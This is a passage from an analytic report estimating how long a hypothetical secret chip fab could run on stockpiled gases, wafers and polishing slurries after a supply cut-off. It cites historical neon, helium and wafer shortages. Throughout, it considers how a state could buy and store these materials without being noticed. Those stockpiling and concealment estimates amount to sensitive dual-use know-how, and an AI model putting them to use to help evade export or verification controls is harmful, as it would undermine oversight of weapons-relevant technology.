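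Temperature affects diborane's shelf life even more than photoresist's. Air Products estimates that the rate of decomposition doubles with every 6 °C of warming. Cooling a cylinder from 20 °C to 2 °C would then slow the reaction eightfold and extend a six-month shelf life to four years. The company calls refrigerated storage very costly and hard to organise across a delivery network with thousands of customers, but a single fab would need to cool only a few cylinders. The fab could also follow the company's advice to test each new cylinder and adjust the flow to make up for lost diborane.

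Disilane and germane, at 12 months each, probably come next. Silane lasts three times as long as disilane but can replace it in only some steps, because disilane deposits silicon at lower temperatures. If both disilane and diborane were two months old at the cut-off, the endurance formula gives 10 more months for disilane and 4 for diborane. Unless the planners arranged for cold storage or a domestic source, a lack of usable diborane could stop the fab before its photoresist expired.

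Hydrides are also the most dangerous gases to store. NOAA's *Chemical Datasheet* gives diborane the highest hazard rating for both health and fire. Air Liquide (2024) warns in a safety data sheet that diborane may ignite spontaneously in air, and calls for locked, well-ventilated storage. Staff should not put out a burning leak unless they can stop the flow, because unburned gas would collect and could explode. Air Liquide's guide for chipmakers adds that oxidising gases should not be stored with flammable ones. A large stock therefore needs several rooms with exhaust fans and gas detectors. A secret programme could skip the permits, but a serious leak would kill staff and might reveal the site.

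Industry standards offer little guidance on storing such gases for years. *Specification for the Shelf Life of a Specialty Gas* (2001), from SEMI, the chip industry's main trade association, recommends minimum shelf lives but covers only quality, not the safety of prolonged storage. SEMI now lists the standard as inactive.

### Helium as a liquid and as a gas

Fabs use helium mainly to carry heat away from wafers. In an etching machine, a thin layer of helium flows between the wafer and its holder to keep the wafer's temperature even. Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Less Helium In Semiconductor Manufacturing* notes that only hydrogen, which is highly reactive, conducts heat better. With any other gas, some steps might take longer, so the fab would produce fewer wafers.

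Producers liquefy helium for long journeys because a litre of liquid becomes about 750 litres of gas, but the liquid boils at −269 °C. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* that the insulated shipping containers hold it for 35 to 48 days. After that, it warms up and gas escapes through the relief valves.

This limit applies to a container with no refrigeration. A refrigerator can turn the escaping vapour back into liquid for as long as it has power. A fab can also let the liquid evaporate, compress the gas and keep it in steel cylinders, where Air Liquide guarantees it for five years. A standard 50-litre cylinder at 200 bar holds about 9 cubic metres of helium, measured at normal pressure. Fifty litres of liquid would give about 37 cubic metres, so compressed storage takes about four times the space, not counting the steel.

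### Gases made on site

At the 1998 rates that Williams and colleagues report, the reference fab would need about 1,700 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. Air Liquide sells on-site plants that produce 4,000 to 65,000 cubic metres an hour (Air Liquide, 2026), so the smallest would be enough even if a modern process needed twice as much.

Hydrogen can come from natural gas or from splitting water, and BOC, a gas supplier in the Linde group, offers plants for both. It also advertises Linde's fluorine technology, which replaces NF3 and similar gases for cleaning the inside of deposition machines. Fluorine plants pass a current through hydrogen fluoride, which the state would still need to obtain, but ordinary chemical companies make it in bulk from a common mineral.

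### Cylinders for one month

Public figures for gas use are poor, and the estimates here could each be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The neon estimate starts with the number of lasers. The reference fab's 80 lithography passes per wafer amount to 400,000 exposures a month. Six lithography machines could do this running day and night at about 90 wafers an hour each, well below their top speed. The American company Cymer had about 2,500 lasers in fabs in 2015. Cacouris and Rausa, in *How One Light Source Manufacturer Overcame The 2015 Neon Crisis*, expected Cymer's conservation measures to save over 70 million litres of neon a year, or 28,000 litres per laser. If this was half of each laser's consumption, the measures would have cut it from 56,000 litres a year to 28,000.

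World demand suggests a higher figure. Fukuda, who worked for Cymer's Japanese rival Gigaphoton, estimated that 400 million litres of neon were produced in 2015, about 75 million less than demand, and that lithography accounted for about 70% of demand. If Cymer had made more than half of the world's lasers, there were between 2,500 and 5,000, and each used 66,000 to 133,000 litres a year before the savings. A reasonable planning figure after the savings is 50,000 litres per laser a year, or 25,000 litres a month for six lasers.

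The only workable way to estimate helium use per wafer is to divide the chip industry's total consumption by its wafer output. World helium production was about 190 million cubic metres in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, cite a Moody's analyst's estimate that chip companies take about a quarter of it. If the world's fabs process the equivalent of 150 million 300 mm wafers a year, ten times TSMC's shipments, each wafer takes about 0.3 cubic metres. The reference fab would then use 1,600 cubic metres a month, or perhaps several times more, because advanced chips go through more etching steps than average.

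NF3 can represent all the etching and cleaning gases, which total 0.8 tonnes a month at the 1998 rates. Those rates are scaled up by wafer area, as Semiconductor Digest recommended for specialty gases when fabs moved from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers. Diborane has no published rate, but at the 1998 rate for arsine, the fab would need 15 grams of diborane a month. Matheson, an American supplier, sells a 43.8-litre cylinder that holds about 340 grams of diborane at a concentration of just under 5%.

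| Gas | Use per month | Contents of one cylinder | Cylinders per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 25,000 litres | 6,000 litres | about 4 |
| Helium | 1,600 cubic metres | 9 cubic metres | about 180 |
| NF3, for all etching and cleaning gases | 800 kg | 20 kg (assumed) | about 40 |
| Diborane mixture | 15 g of diborane | 340 g of diborane | less than 0.1 |

Even if the fab used a hundred times more diborane than assumed, it would empty only four or five cylinders a month. Helium is much bulkier, and a year's supply would fill about 2,100 cylinders. These would weigh nearly 140 tonnes empty and, standing side by side, cover about 110 square metres, the floor area of a medium-sized storeroom. The same helium would fit into one tank container as a liquid, if the operators could keep it cold.

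### How recycling stretches a stock

If a fab recovers a share r of the gas it uses, it draws only the remaining 1 − r from the stock. For a gas that does not age, the endurance becomes

**E = S/(cW(1 − r)).**

A helium stock that would last four months without recycling would last 4/(1 − 0.7), or about 13 months, at 70% recovery, 20 months at 80%, and 40 months at 90%. Each additional percentage point of recovery extends the supply by more than the one before.

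Claims about how much helium fabs recover differ widely. According to TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026), TSMC recovers 80–90% at its leading fabs. Samsung has installed a recovery system on some of its production lines, and TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) cites a projection that extending it to all lines would cut the company's total helium use by about 18.6%. With that reduction, a four-month stock would last less than five months.

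The two figures may measure different things. A fab uses helium to cool wafers, find leaks, flush pipes and carry other gases into deposition machines. A recovery unit can capture most of a fairly clean stream, but helium leaves a deposition chamber mixed with silane and reaction products, and helium from a leak test mostly escapes into the room. If the machines connected to a recovery unit use 40% of a fab's helium and the unit captures 90% of that, the fab recovers only 36% of its helium overall, and a four-month stock lasts a little over six months.

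Neon is easier to recycle because nearly all of it passes through a few lasers. According to Cacouris and Rausa, the spent gas is more than 95% neon. Gigaphoton later recovered 85% of the gas from five krypton fluoride lasers in a field test and 92% from one argon fluoride laser in its laboratory. Semiconductor Digest has since reported that Cymer approved another company's recycling system for Cymer lasers. At 90% recovery, the reference fab would use up less than one bottle of neon every two months.

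The saving from recycling could be counted twice. A company that already recycles probably states its stock in months of purchases, and that figure would already include the saving.

### The neon shortages of 2014 and 2022

Neon makes up only 0.0018% of the air, so producers collect it at very large air separation plants, most of which serve steel mills. The Soviet Union built many such plants with equipment for capturing rare gases. DeCarlo and Goodman (2022) estimated in *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* that Ukraine supplied about 70% of chipmakers' neon in 2014, when Russia occupied Crimea. The two largest purifiers were in Odessa.

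Neon prices rose steeply, though the sources disagree about by how much. Fukuda reported that the price of a 6,000-litre bottle rose from about $1,000 to about $6,000 by late 2015. Cacouris and Rausa mention both tenfold and twentyfold increases. Ukrainian customs data collected by DeCarlo and Goodman show a smaller rise, from $51 per cubic metre in 2014 to $174 in 2015, probably because the data include other rare gases, unpurified neon and sales under older contracts.

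Chipmakers faced cuts of at least 15% in neon deliveries. In Japan, suppliers predicted that neon would run out by the end of August 2015, which would have closed nearly every fab in the country. Cymer first changed the settings on its lasers, which reduced neon use by about 30% within weeks but made them somewhat less efficient. It then rewrote the software that controls how much fresh gas a laser receives. Testing such a change normally takes six to nine months on a few machines, but Cymer used more than 40 machines in a dozen fabs. By September it could offer all its customers a 50% cut in neon use with no loss of performance. Gigaphoton offered savings of 25% to 50%, depending on the laser, and shortened its tests of new gas suppliers from 6 to 12 months to as little as one month.

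Suppliers resumed deliveries at about the same time, so the software may not be the only reason the fabs stayed open. Still, the episode shows how quickly engineers can cut gas use when they have to. But a hidden fab could not make the same savings with recent lasers, because these presumably have the improved software already.

Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 was a more severe test. By 11 March, the Ukrainian suppliers Cryoin and Ingas had stopped production. Ukraine still supplied about half of the world's neon and nearly all the chip-grade neon that the United States imported. Neon prices had already tripled after China closed steel mills to reduce pollution before the Winter Olympics. Qualifying a new source could take 3 to 18 months.

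Even so, no large chipmaker is known to have stopped a production line for lack of neon. TrendForce had predicted that none would in the short term. Some firms had stockpiled neon after 2014, though they published few figures, and others had found additional suppliers. DeCarlo and Goodman noted that China had added a lot of capacity and that ASML bought only about 20% of its neon from the region. SPIE's *Supplying noble gases for photonics in war time* reported that laser makers cut consumption by another 25% to 70% through software, better processes and reuse of spent gas. TSMC announced plans to produce some neon in Taiwan.

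Neon is one of the easiest materials for a hidden fab to stockpile. A two-year supply is about 100 bottles, which would have cost $600,000 even at Fukuda's late 2015 price. A state with large steel mills might not need a stockpile. The air drawn in each month by the reference fab's own nitrogen plant would also contain about 29,000 litres of neon, slightly more than the lasers use. No plant captures all of it, and capturing it at such a small plant would make no commercial sense, but a state might accept the cost to keep the fab secret.

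### The helium shock of 2026

Helium comes from natural gas fields, and Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply in 2025. Qatar stopped production on 2 March 2026, after Iranian attacks on its gas complex at Ras Laffan. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped about 200 special helium shipping containers, which cost about $1 million each. Spot prices doubled within three weeks, though spot sales normally make up only about 2% of the market, according to Chan.

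South Korea had bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar the year before. Taiwan's exposure is less certain. TrendForce's March article put Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium at about 30%, while Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, put Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, which include other gases, at nearly 88%.

Estimates of the stocks varied just as much.

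| Holder | Helium stock | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung and SK Hynix | About six months | Korean newspaper, relayed by TrendForce in March |
| South Korea | About four months | Government officials, relayed by TrendForce in April |
| TSMC | More than two months | Taiwanese newspaper, relayed by TrendForce in March |
| Chipmakers in general | About six weeks | Helium consultant, cited by Tom's Hardware |

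Samsung and SK Hynix declined to discuss their inventories with Chan, so the six-month figure has not been directly confirmed. The consultant's estimate of six weeks falls within the 35 to 48 days that a container keeps helium liquid, so he may have been thinking only of liquid storage. A stock lasting several months would have to include compressed gas, helium in refrigerated tanks, or helium that suppliers held for their customers.

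Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, told Chan in March that the real shortage was a few weeks away, though he expected chipmakers to be among the first to be supplied. Tom's Hardware described the industry as counting the weeks until its stockpiles ran out. Silicon Semiconductor's *IDTechEx looks at sustainable helium use* reports that chipmakers had slowed production in earlier helium shortages because the gas is hard to store for long.

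Production held up this time. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or output after ten weeks. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, expected the disruption to cut its profit margin by about half a percentage point. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reported that Qatar's exports were still severely limited in late October. In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had heard of no plant closures. The clearest sign of strain in that article was at Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota, where one of three suppliers had restricted its deliveries.

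By then the disruption had lasted eight months, longer than any of the stocks in the table would have lasted. The fabs must have kept running on new deliveries, with the stocks covering the gap while suppliers rearranged their routes. Without Qatar, about 70% of world supply remained, nearly three times what chipmakers use. Chipmakers could easily outbid other buyers, because helium accounts for less than 1% of the cost of making a wafer. Samsung and SK Hynix signed additional long-term contracts with Linde and Air Products at higher prices. By July the United States had become the leading helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Suppliers could also draw on underground caverns, which the Moody's analyst said hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year.

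A hidden fab could do none of this after the cut-off. No fab had to run on its stock alone during the neon shortages or the helium shock, so these events are weak evidence of how long a stockpile would last. But even companies with every reason to prepare held only two to six months of helium. A state that plans to cheat could hold more, though buying several years' supply might attract attention in such a tight market.

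Governments have begun to protect their helium supplies. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April, and China followed with a temporary ban on 10 July. In *China's temporary helium export ban*, Hsiao (2026) interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the supply problems to last. Euronews' *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (2026) described Europe as scrambling to secure its share. A state with its own gas fields and liquefaction plants might not be cut off from helium at all.

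### Tungsten hexafluoride and dichlorosilane

Supplies of two other gases tightened in 2026, when war and trade disputes were also draining stocks of other precursors. One was tungsten hexafluoride, which fabs use to fill tiny vertical contacts with tungsten metal. Its price tripled in a year to more than 1,700 yuan (about $250) per kilogram, according to Ma (2026) in *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?*. China had restricted tungsten exports, and two Japanese makers of the gas reportedly planned to stop production in July as their inventories dwindled. Air Liquide gives the gas a shelf life of 24 months, so a fab that bought early could have outlasted a fairly long interruption.

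Dichlorosilane, which is used to deposit films containing silicon, also has a shelf life of 24 months. Here the buyer's government created the obstacle, because China makes importers pay deposits on the Japanese product. Japan leads the world in the purest grades, according to Fortune's *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (2026), but China said the measure protects its own producers. If those producers can reach the purity that a 7 nm process needs, a hidden fab in China would have a domestic source. Otherwise, the deposits make stockpiling the Japanese product up to twice as expensive.

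## Silicon wafers: easy to store and easy to clean again

A blank wafer keeps better than photoresist and most reactive gases. It is a single crystal of silicon about 0.8 mm thick, with a mirror polish. The crystal does not change at room temperature. Only its surface ages, and a fab already has the equipment to inspect and clean it.

### What happens to a wafer in its box

Bare silicon reacts with air and grows about a nanometre of oxide, mostly within days. This native oxide shields the silicon underneath, so growth almost stops. Many wafers leave the factory with an oxide film because the final cleaning bath produces one. Dilute hydrofluoric acid removes the oxide quickly, so it does not limit storage.

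Organic films cause more trouble. They come from vapours in the air and from the plastic of the box. Saga and Hattori report in *Characterization of trace organic contamination on silicon surfaces in semiconductor manufacturing* that traces of organic material can cloud the surface, weaken the thin insulating layer in a transistor, and make deposited films grow unevenly. Heating drives off most of the molecules, but the carbon left behind can still damage the device.

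Tsunoda (1997), in *Method of storing and transporting wafers*, a patent application from the wafer maker Shin-Etsu Handotai, measured how fast such films build up. He put 150 mm wafers in polypropylene cases, replaced the air with pure nitrogen, taped the cases shut and kept them for four weeks at five temperatures from −20 to 24 °C. Each week he tested some of the wafers with drops of water, which spread out on a clean wafer but bead up on an organic film. The film grew quickly at 24 °C, slightly at 15 °C and hardly at all at 5 °C or below. Nitrogen could not prevent the film because the case was giving off the vapour. Miraial's 300 mm shipping boxes are made of polycarbonate and PBT, another hard plastic, according to the company's *Product Information*, so films may grow at a different rate in them.

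Haze is a cloudiness caused by tiny particles that form on the polished surface over time. Obeng and Vajda suspected that it comes from hydrogen that enters the silicon during polishing and cleaning (*Control of time-dependent haze in the manufacture of integrated circuits*, a patent from AT&T Bell Laboratories). In storage the hydrogen escapes and reacts with oxygen or moisture at the surface. Fabry, Grundner and colleagues (1994) mainly blamed water that the surface picks up from the air (*Process for producing storage-stable silicon wafer surfaces having advantageous oxidation properties*, a patent from the German wafer maker Wacker). They left wafers for seven days at 22 °C in air saturated with water vapour. Untreated wafers became hazy, while wafers with a thin protective coating stayed clear. The coating comes off when the fab first oxidises the wafer in a furnace.

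Obeng and Vajda reported that wafers in unsealed boxes had a half-life of only about seven days in ordinary clean-room air. Their longest experiment followed 100 wafers, divided into three groups, for 144 days.

| Storage | Haze over 144 days |
|---|---|
| Unsealed box in clean-room air | Developed rapidly |
| Open cassette in a nitrogen cabinet | Developed slowly |
| Unsealed box in a nitrogen cabinet | No measurable change |

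The last result is encouraging for a stockpiler because staff opened the cabinet several times a day. In a separate 35-day test, soaking the wafers in 75 °C water for ten minutes before storage also slowed the haze.

Boxes can shed particles too, mainly when wafers rub against their plastic supports. This is more of a problem in transport than when the boxes sit still in a warehouse.

### Why the storage limit is soft

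Wafers carry no expiry date. *Factors That Could Make Stored Wafers Ineffective* (2022), by the American supplier Wafer World, states that unused wafers can keep for 18 months under controlled conditions and still perform at their best. The company's *How Long Do Wafers Last?* (2023) also recommends using them within 18 months. Wafer World lists 18–22 °C and 40–60% humidity as typical for storage areas in fabs.

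These conditions are warmer and damper than those that worked best in the experiments. A state that sealed its wafers in dry nitrogen and kept them at 5 °C could probably store them for longer than 18 months, but the experiments ran for only weeks or months, so they cannot show how much longer. As with photoresist, staff would need to let the boxes warm up before opening them.

The fab can also check a wafer before use with a laser scanner, which counts particles and measures haze without touching the surface. A mixture of ammonia and hydrogen peroxide then removes many particles and organic films, and hydrofluoric acid removes the oxide. The reference fab needs these chemicals anyway. It should clean old wafers shortly before use, because wafers at Bell Laboratories hazed within days of a cleaning bath.

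Wafers that are still hazy after cleaning need repolishing, which Obeng and Vajda describe as expensive and slow. Specialised companies routinely strip the old films off used test wafers and repolish the silicon. A hidden fab could install its own small polishing line.

Repolishing is less suitable for epitaxial wafers, which are often used for advanced logic chips. These wafers have an extra layer of very pure silicon, typically a few micrometres thick, grown on top. Cleaning barely affects this layer, but repolishing could remove much of it, and the fab would need a suitable reactor to regrow it. Cold storage is therefore more valuable for these wafers, and Tsunoda's patent application explicitly covers them.

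Wafers must also be flat, because at the finest layers a lithography machine keeps the image sharp over a height of only about a tenth of a micrometre. A repolished wafer may be clean but no longer flat enough, especially near the edge, though the fab could still use it for tests. Metal contamination can be harder to reverse, because metals such as copper can diffuse into silicon even at room temperature, and surface cleaning cannot remove them from there. Sealed boxes should prevent contamination, but a fab that bought wafers of uncertain origin would have to test for it.

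### Two years' supply in a warehouse

Over 24 months the reference fab starts 120,000 wafers. At 25 wafers to a box and 128 g per wafer, that makes 4,800 boxes and about 15 tonnes of silicon.

The fab also needs test wafers, which check that a machine is working properly, and monitor wafers, which go through a step to show what it did. The 30% allowance is an assumption, and a small fab may need more because each machine requires regular checks however few products pass through it. But a fab can reuse many of these wafers. MIT Press' *A Quake Breaks a Supply Chain* (2020), a book chapter about Intel's response to the 2011 earthquake in Japan, reports that Intel's engineers found a way to clean and reuse test wafers they would otherwise have scrapped.

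The floor area estimate below assumes that each packed box is a 40 cm cube. A standard European pallet of 1.2 by 0.8 metres then holds 24 boxes in four layers.

| 24-month stock | Product wafers only | With 30% for tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 120,000 | 156,000 |
| Boxes | 4,800 | 6,240 |
| Silicon | 15 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Pallets | 200 | 260 |
| Floor area of the pallets | 190 m² | 250 m² |

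The larger stock would cover about as much floor as a tennis court. Racks three pallets high would reduce that to a third, plus aisles. About eight large lorries could deliver it. At an assumed price of $150 a wafer, it would cost $23 million, which is little compared with the cost of an advanced fab. Refrigerating it would require a cold store like those food companies use.

The fab also needs pods to carry wafers between machines. About 15,000 unfinished wafers on the line would fill 600 pods, at 25 wafers per pod. *Rising material costs and FOUP shortages threaten semiconductor supply chains* (Liu, 2026) reported a shortage of these pods as chipmakers expanded. But the pods last for years, so the state could buy nearly all the fab needs before it opened.

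### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 stopped Shin-Etsu's plant at Shirakawa, which made about 20% of the world's 300 mm wafers. MIT Press puts the plant's output at 600,000 to 700,000 wafers a month, while *Japan earthquake impact on semiconductor industry* (Chai) gives a capacity of up to 800,000. The American company MEMC also stopped its plant at Utsunomiya. Together the two plants accounted for a quarter of world silicon wafer production, according to an analysis by the research firm IHS iSuppli, republished in *Japan earthquake suspends supply of raw material* (Cuya, 2011).

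Wafer plants are slow to restart. Each crystal takes more than a day to pull from molten silicon, and the earthquake ruined the crystals that were growing. When the power failed, the molten silicon froze in the machines. Inspectors needed almost a month to assess the damage, while aftershocks continued and the region's power supply remained unreliable.

Estimates of chipmakers' wafer stocks differed. Chai put them at two to three months. A Merrill Lynch analyst quoted in Liu's *Merrill Lynch Forecasts Wafer Shortage to Hit Chipmakers in May* (2011) thought chipmakers held four to five weeks' worth at most, and that TSMC had about 30 days' worth. Industry sources told DIGITIMES (2011) that makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, had one to two months' worth. Analysts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw* (2011) expected supplies of 300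 mm wafers to last through May.

Shirakawa recovered faster than some had feared; one iSuppli analyst did not expect it to reach full strength until October. CHEManager's *Shin-Etsu Aims To Lift Output At Quake-Hit Plant By Late June* (2011) dates the partial restart to 20 April. MIT Press gives 28 April, the day Shin-Etsu announced its progress, and dates the return to full production to 1 July, more than three and a half months after the earthquake. While Shirakawa recovered, Shin-Etsu shipped wafers it had made before the earthquake and drew on its other plants, according to a company statement carried by Evertiq (2011). MEMC aimed for full 300 mm production by mid-May, according to Evertiq's *MEMC resumes wafer production in Japan*.

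The trade article *Silicon semiconductor wafer shipments edged up from Q1 2010 to Q1 2011* (2011) predicted that wafer shipments would probably fall in the second quarter. Instead, they rose nearly 5%, from 2,287 million square inches to the 2,393 million reported in *Shipments of Worldwide Silicon Wafer Area Increased by 2%*. These totals include wafers of all sizes and wafers from suppliers' stocks, so they do not show that 300 mm production had recovered.

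Judging by sales, chip output barely suffered. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Grow 3.7% in First Half of 2011* (2011) reported that worldwide chip sales fell by 2% from the first quarter to the second. The earthquake had also damaged chip factories, so even this small drop may not have been due to a shortage of wafers. Intel did not stop any of its fabs, and TSMC's revenue grew by 4.9% over the same period (TSMC, 2011), although one analyst had warned that it might shrink.

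Such modest stocks were enough partly because they only had to cover the shortfall in deliveries. If deliveries fall by a quarter and a fab keeps running at full speed, it draws only a quarter of its needs from stock, so one month's supply lasts four months, slightly longer than Shirakawa took to recover. After a complete cut-off, the same stock would last one month.

The shortage affected some buyers more than others. Samsung had five other wafer suppliers and was barely affected, according to a market analysis reported by Evertiq. Grace Semiconductor, a smaller chipmaker in Shanghai, told the Los Angeles Times that two-thirds of its wafers came from Japan. The iSuppli analyst expected Shin-Etsu to supply its largest customers first.

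### Could wafers stop the fab?

Ageing is unlikely to make wafers the limiting material. Suppose the state holds a 24-month stock that is two months old at the cut-off. If Wafer World's 18 months is taken as a shelf life, the endurance formula gives 16 months, compared with 4 to 11 months for photoresist within its labelled life. If inspection and cleaning keep the wafers usable for longer, the limit is the size of the stock, which is 24 months. A state that wanted three years of production could buy 50% more wafers.

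Wafers could still run out first if the state could not buy enough of them unnoticed. The 156,000 wafers are a tiny quantity on the world market, with a combined area of about 17 million square inches. SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments Set New Record in Q2 2022* (2022) reported shipments of 3,704 million square inches in that quarter. The Shirakawa plant could have made the whole stock in about a week in 2011. But only a few companies make most of the world's 300 mm wafers, and a large order from an unknown customer would stand out.

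A declared fab could order wafers on the hidden fab's behalf. A fab that normally used 50,000 wafers a month and ordered 10% extra would take 31 months to collect 156,000, and its purchases would exceed its recorded production. Shortages provide some cover for extra orders, as in 2022, when Wafer World described chipmakers as hoarding wafers. A state could avoid foreign suppliers altogether if its own industry made suitable 300 mm wafers, as China's may.

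Buying slowly also makes the stock older. If the fab used the oldest wafers first, it would open every box 24 to 31 months after purchase, well past the recommended 18 months. Making the purchases less conspicuous would therefore make the fab more dependent on cold, dry storage and on cleaning.

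## Slurries, cleaning liquids and precursors: the bulky part of the stock

Polishing slurry and cleaning liquids would fill far more of a hidden warehouse than photoresist or wafers. Of the materials in this section, slurry is the most likely to spoil. The acids and solvents that clean wafers keep better, but a fab uses so much of them that a large state would probably make them instead of storing them. Precursors, the chemicals that form thin films on the wafer, take up little room, but some react violently with air.

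### Why slurries age

A slurry is mostly water, with fine particles of silica, alumina or ceria (cerium oxide) suspended in it. The particles carry electric charges of the same sign, so they repel each other. Many slurries also contain a dispersant, a polymer that coats the particles and helps keep them apart. If the acidity drifts, the charge can weaken, and the particles then stick together when they collide. Silica also dissolves slightly in alkaline water and can settle back onto other particles, so the larger ones slowly grow.

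Even very stable slurries may settle over long periods, as Johl and Singh note in *Optimum process performance through better CMP slurry management*, an article from the early 2000s. Stirring can usually spread the settled particles out again, but it may not break up clumps. Slurry that dries on the rim of a drum leaves hard flakes, which can fall back into the liquid.

Cold is a particular danger because even brief exposure to freezing temperatures can turn some slurries into a lumpy gel that no longer disperses. Johl and Singh advise fabs to keep slurry below about 45 °C and to check that deliveries have not cooled to about 10 °C or below, though this lower limit varies by product. A safety sheet for PACE's *CMP Slurry* also includes instructions to protect the product from freezing and keep it tightly closed.

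Hwang, Park and Kim (2024), in *The Stability Evaluation of Ceria Slurry Using Polymer Dispersants with Varying Contents*, stored a commercial ceria slurry in four ways for three months. The slurry initially had a particle size of 228 nm and a pH of 8.48.

| Storage for three months | Particle size | pH |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, 25 °C | 246 nm | 8.37 |
| 4 °C | 260 nm | 8.18 |
| 60 °C | 289 nm | 7.73 |
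| Open to the air, 25 °C | 337 nm | 7.07 |

The slurry in the open container aged fastest, perhaps because carbon dioxide from the air made it more acidic. The refrigerated slurry aged faster than the sealed slurry at room temperature, so a hidden fab would need a cool store for its photoresist and a separate store at room temperature for its slurry.

Moderate temperature changes do less harm. Othman, Babu and colleagues (2021), in *Storage Temperature Effects on the Slurry Health Parameters and SiO2 Removal Rates*, kept a ceria slurry at 15, 25 or 45 °C for three weeks. Particle size, pH and most other properties returned to normal once the slurry was back at 25 °C, but dissolved oxygen did not recover within six hours. They concluded that warm storage binds more oxygen to the ceria, which makes it less reactive, so it removes material from the wafer more slowly. A fab could partly compensate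 by polishing for longer.

### How clumps scratch wafers

Large particles in a slurry can scratch the surface it is meant to smooth. Remsen, Anjur and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of large particle count in fumed silica slurries*, polished silicon dioxide films and found that the number of scratches rose in proportion to the number of large particles. The particles that caused scratches were more than 0.68 micrometres across.

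Crawford, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Shear thickening and defect formation of fumed silica CMP slurries*, added potassium chloride to a slurry containing 25% silica to make its particles clump, and measured how it thickened under fast flow while it polished a wafer. The thickened slurry left up to seven times as many scratches as one that had not thickened. It also contained many particles of 300 nm or more, while the researchers detected none in the other slurry. The experiment shows what clumping does to a wafer, but not how soon a stored slurry would clump, because salt and flow caused these clumps.

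Storage tests rarely check whether aged slurry scratches wafers; they measure its particles. In Hwang and colleagues' sealed container, the average particle size grew by 18 nm in three months. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 370 nm after two years, still well below Remsen and colleagues' threshold. But a few large clumps can cause scratches without changing the average much. Entegris, an American company that sells filters and particle counters to fabs, warns that yields can suffer when large particles make up as little as 0.005% of a slurry.

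Seo and Park (2004) had less reassuring results in *Annealing Effects on the Mixed Abrasive Slurry*, where they stored a silica slurry for 30 days and measured it with an instrument designed for coarse particles. The mean particle size rose from 1.32 to 1.72 micrometres. In a diluted version with added alumina powder, it rose from 3.0 to 6.5 micrometres, but when they heated the alumina to 1,500 °C before adding it, the mean rose only from 1.0 to 1.29 micrometres. The recipe therefore affects how well a slurry keeps, and a planner could choose products partly for how well they keep.

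Pumping can also degrade a slurry. According to Semiconductor Digest, slurry in a typical production fab circulates through the pipes about 100 times before a machine uses it. Johl and Singh describe a test in which some pumping systems had measurably increased the number of large particles after an hour. With a different pump, the slurry changed little over 1,000 circuits. A small fab with full-size tanks and pipes would use each batch more slowly, so the slurry would circulate more times before use.

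Filtering may make some old slurry usable again. Johl and Singh write that it can reduce defects and make polishing more consistent, and that a filter at the polishing machine helps more if it catches more of the particles. But badly aged slurry would clog filters quickly, and the state would have to stockpile filters too.

### Shelf life, peroxide and homemade slurry

Public shelf lives for slurries are hard to find. Patsnap's *How to Ensure Colloidal Silica Stability during Long-Term Storage* gives 6 to 12 months as the industry standard for colloidal silica, but Patsnap is a research software company, not a slurry supplier. If its range is right and the slurry is two months old at the cut-off, the endurance formula gives 4 to 10 months, about the same as for photoresist used within its labelled life. Slurry might therefore be the limiting material for a fab that relied on drums of the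 ready-made product.

Once a fab adds hydrogen peroxide to a slurry, to soften the metal so that the slurry's particles can remove it, the mixture lasts only days. *Stabilized slurry compositions* (2003), a patent from Air Liquide, gives a working life of 6 to 7 days for a tungsten slurry with 2% peroxide and about 2 days for one with 4%. The peroxide content falls by about 0.1 percentage points a day. Trace metals speed up the loss, and warming the slurry by 10 °C can make it about 2.2 times as fast. The patent proposes adding a small amount of a phosphate salt to bind the metals.

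A fab can avoid most of the problem by storing peroxide separately and mixing it in shortly before use, which is already normal practice. Entegris' *Multivariable Process Monitoring to Enhance CMP Yield* describes instruments that take samples during blending and measure the peroxide within minutes, and says that almost every fab has such equipment for its metal slurries.

The state could also store the abrasive as a dry powder, which cannot settle or clump as it can in a slurry. Hwang and colleagues made their own ceria slurry by heating cerium carbonate to 800 °C and milling the powder for three hours with water and a dispersant. Their best version removed 471 nm of silicon dioxide a minute, the same as the commercial slurry, and did so slightly more evenly. In sealed storage, its particles grew from 214 to 227 nm in three months.

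The researchers did not report scratch counts, which matter because a 7 nm process tolerates very few defects. Such a process also needs slurries for several different metals and insulators, each with its own additives. But a state that practised for a year or two before the cut-off could probably make at least some of its slurries from materials that keep for many years.

### How much slurry two years would take

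The volume of slurry depends on how many times the fab polishes each wafer and how much it uses each time. This estimate assumes 25 polishing steps per wafer, which is plausible for a 7 nm chip but uncertain.

Laboratory tests show roughly how much slurry each polishing step uses. Hwang and colleagues pumped slurry onto 200 mm wafers at 180 mL a minute for one minute. Seo and Park used 90 mL a minute for 90 seconds, or 135 mL. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so if slurry use rises with area, the 180 mL becomes 405 mL. It may rise by less, because much of the slurry runs off the pad without touching the wafer.

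| Slurry for the reference fab | At 180 mL a step | At 405 mL a step |
|---|---|---|
| Per wafer | 4.5 litres | 10.1 litres |
| Per month | 22.5 m³ | 51 m³ |
| Over 24 months | 540 m³ | 1,215 m³ |
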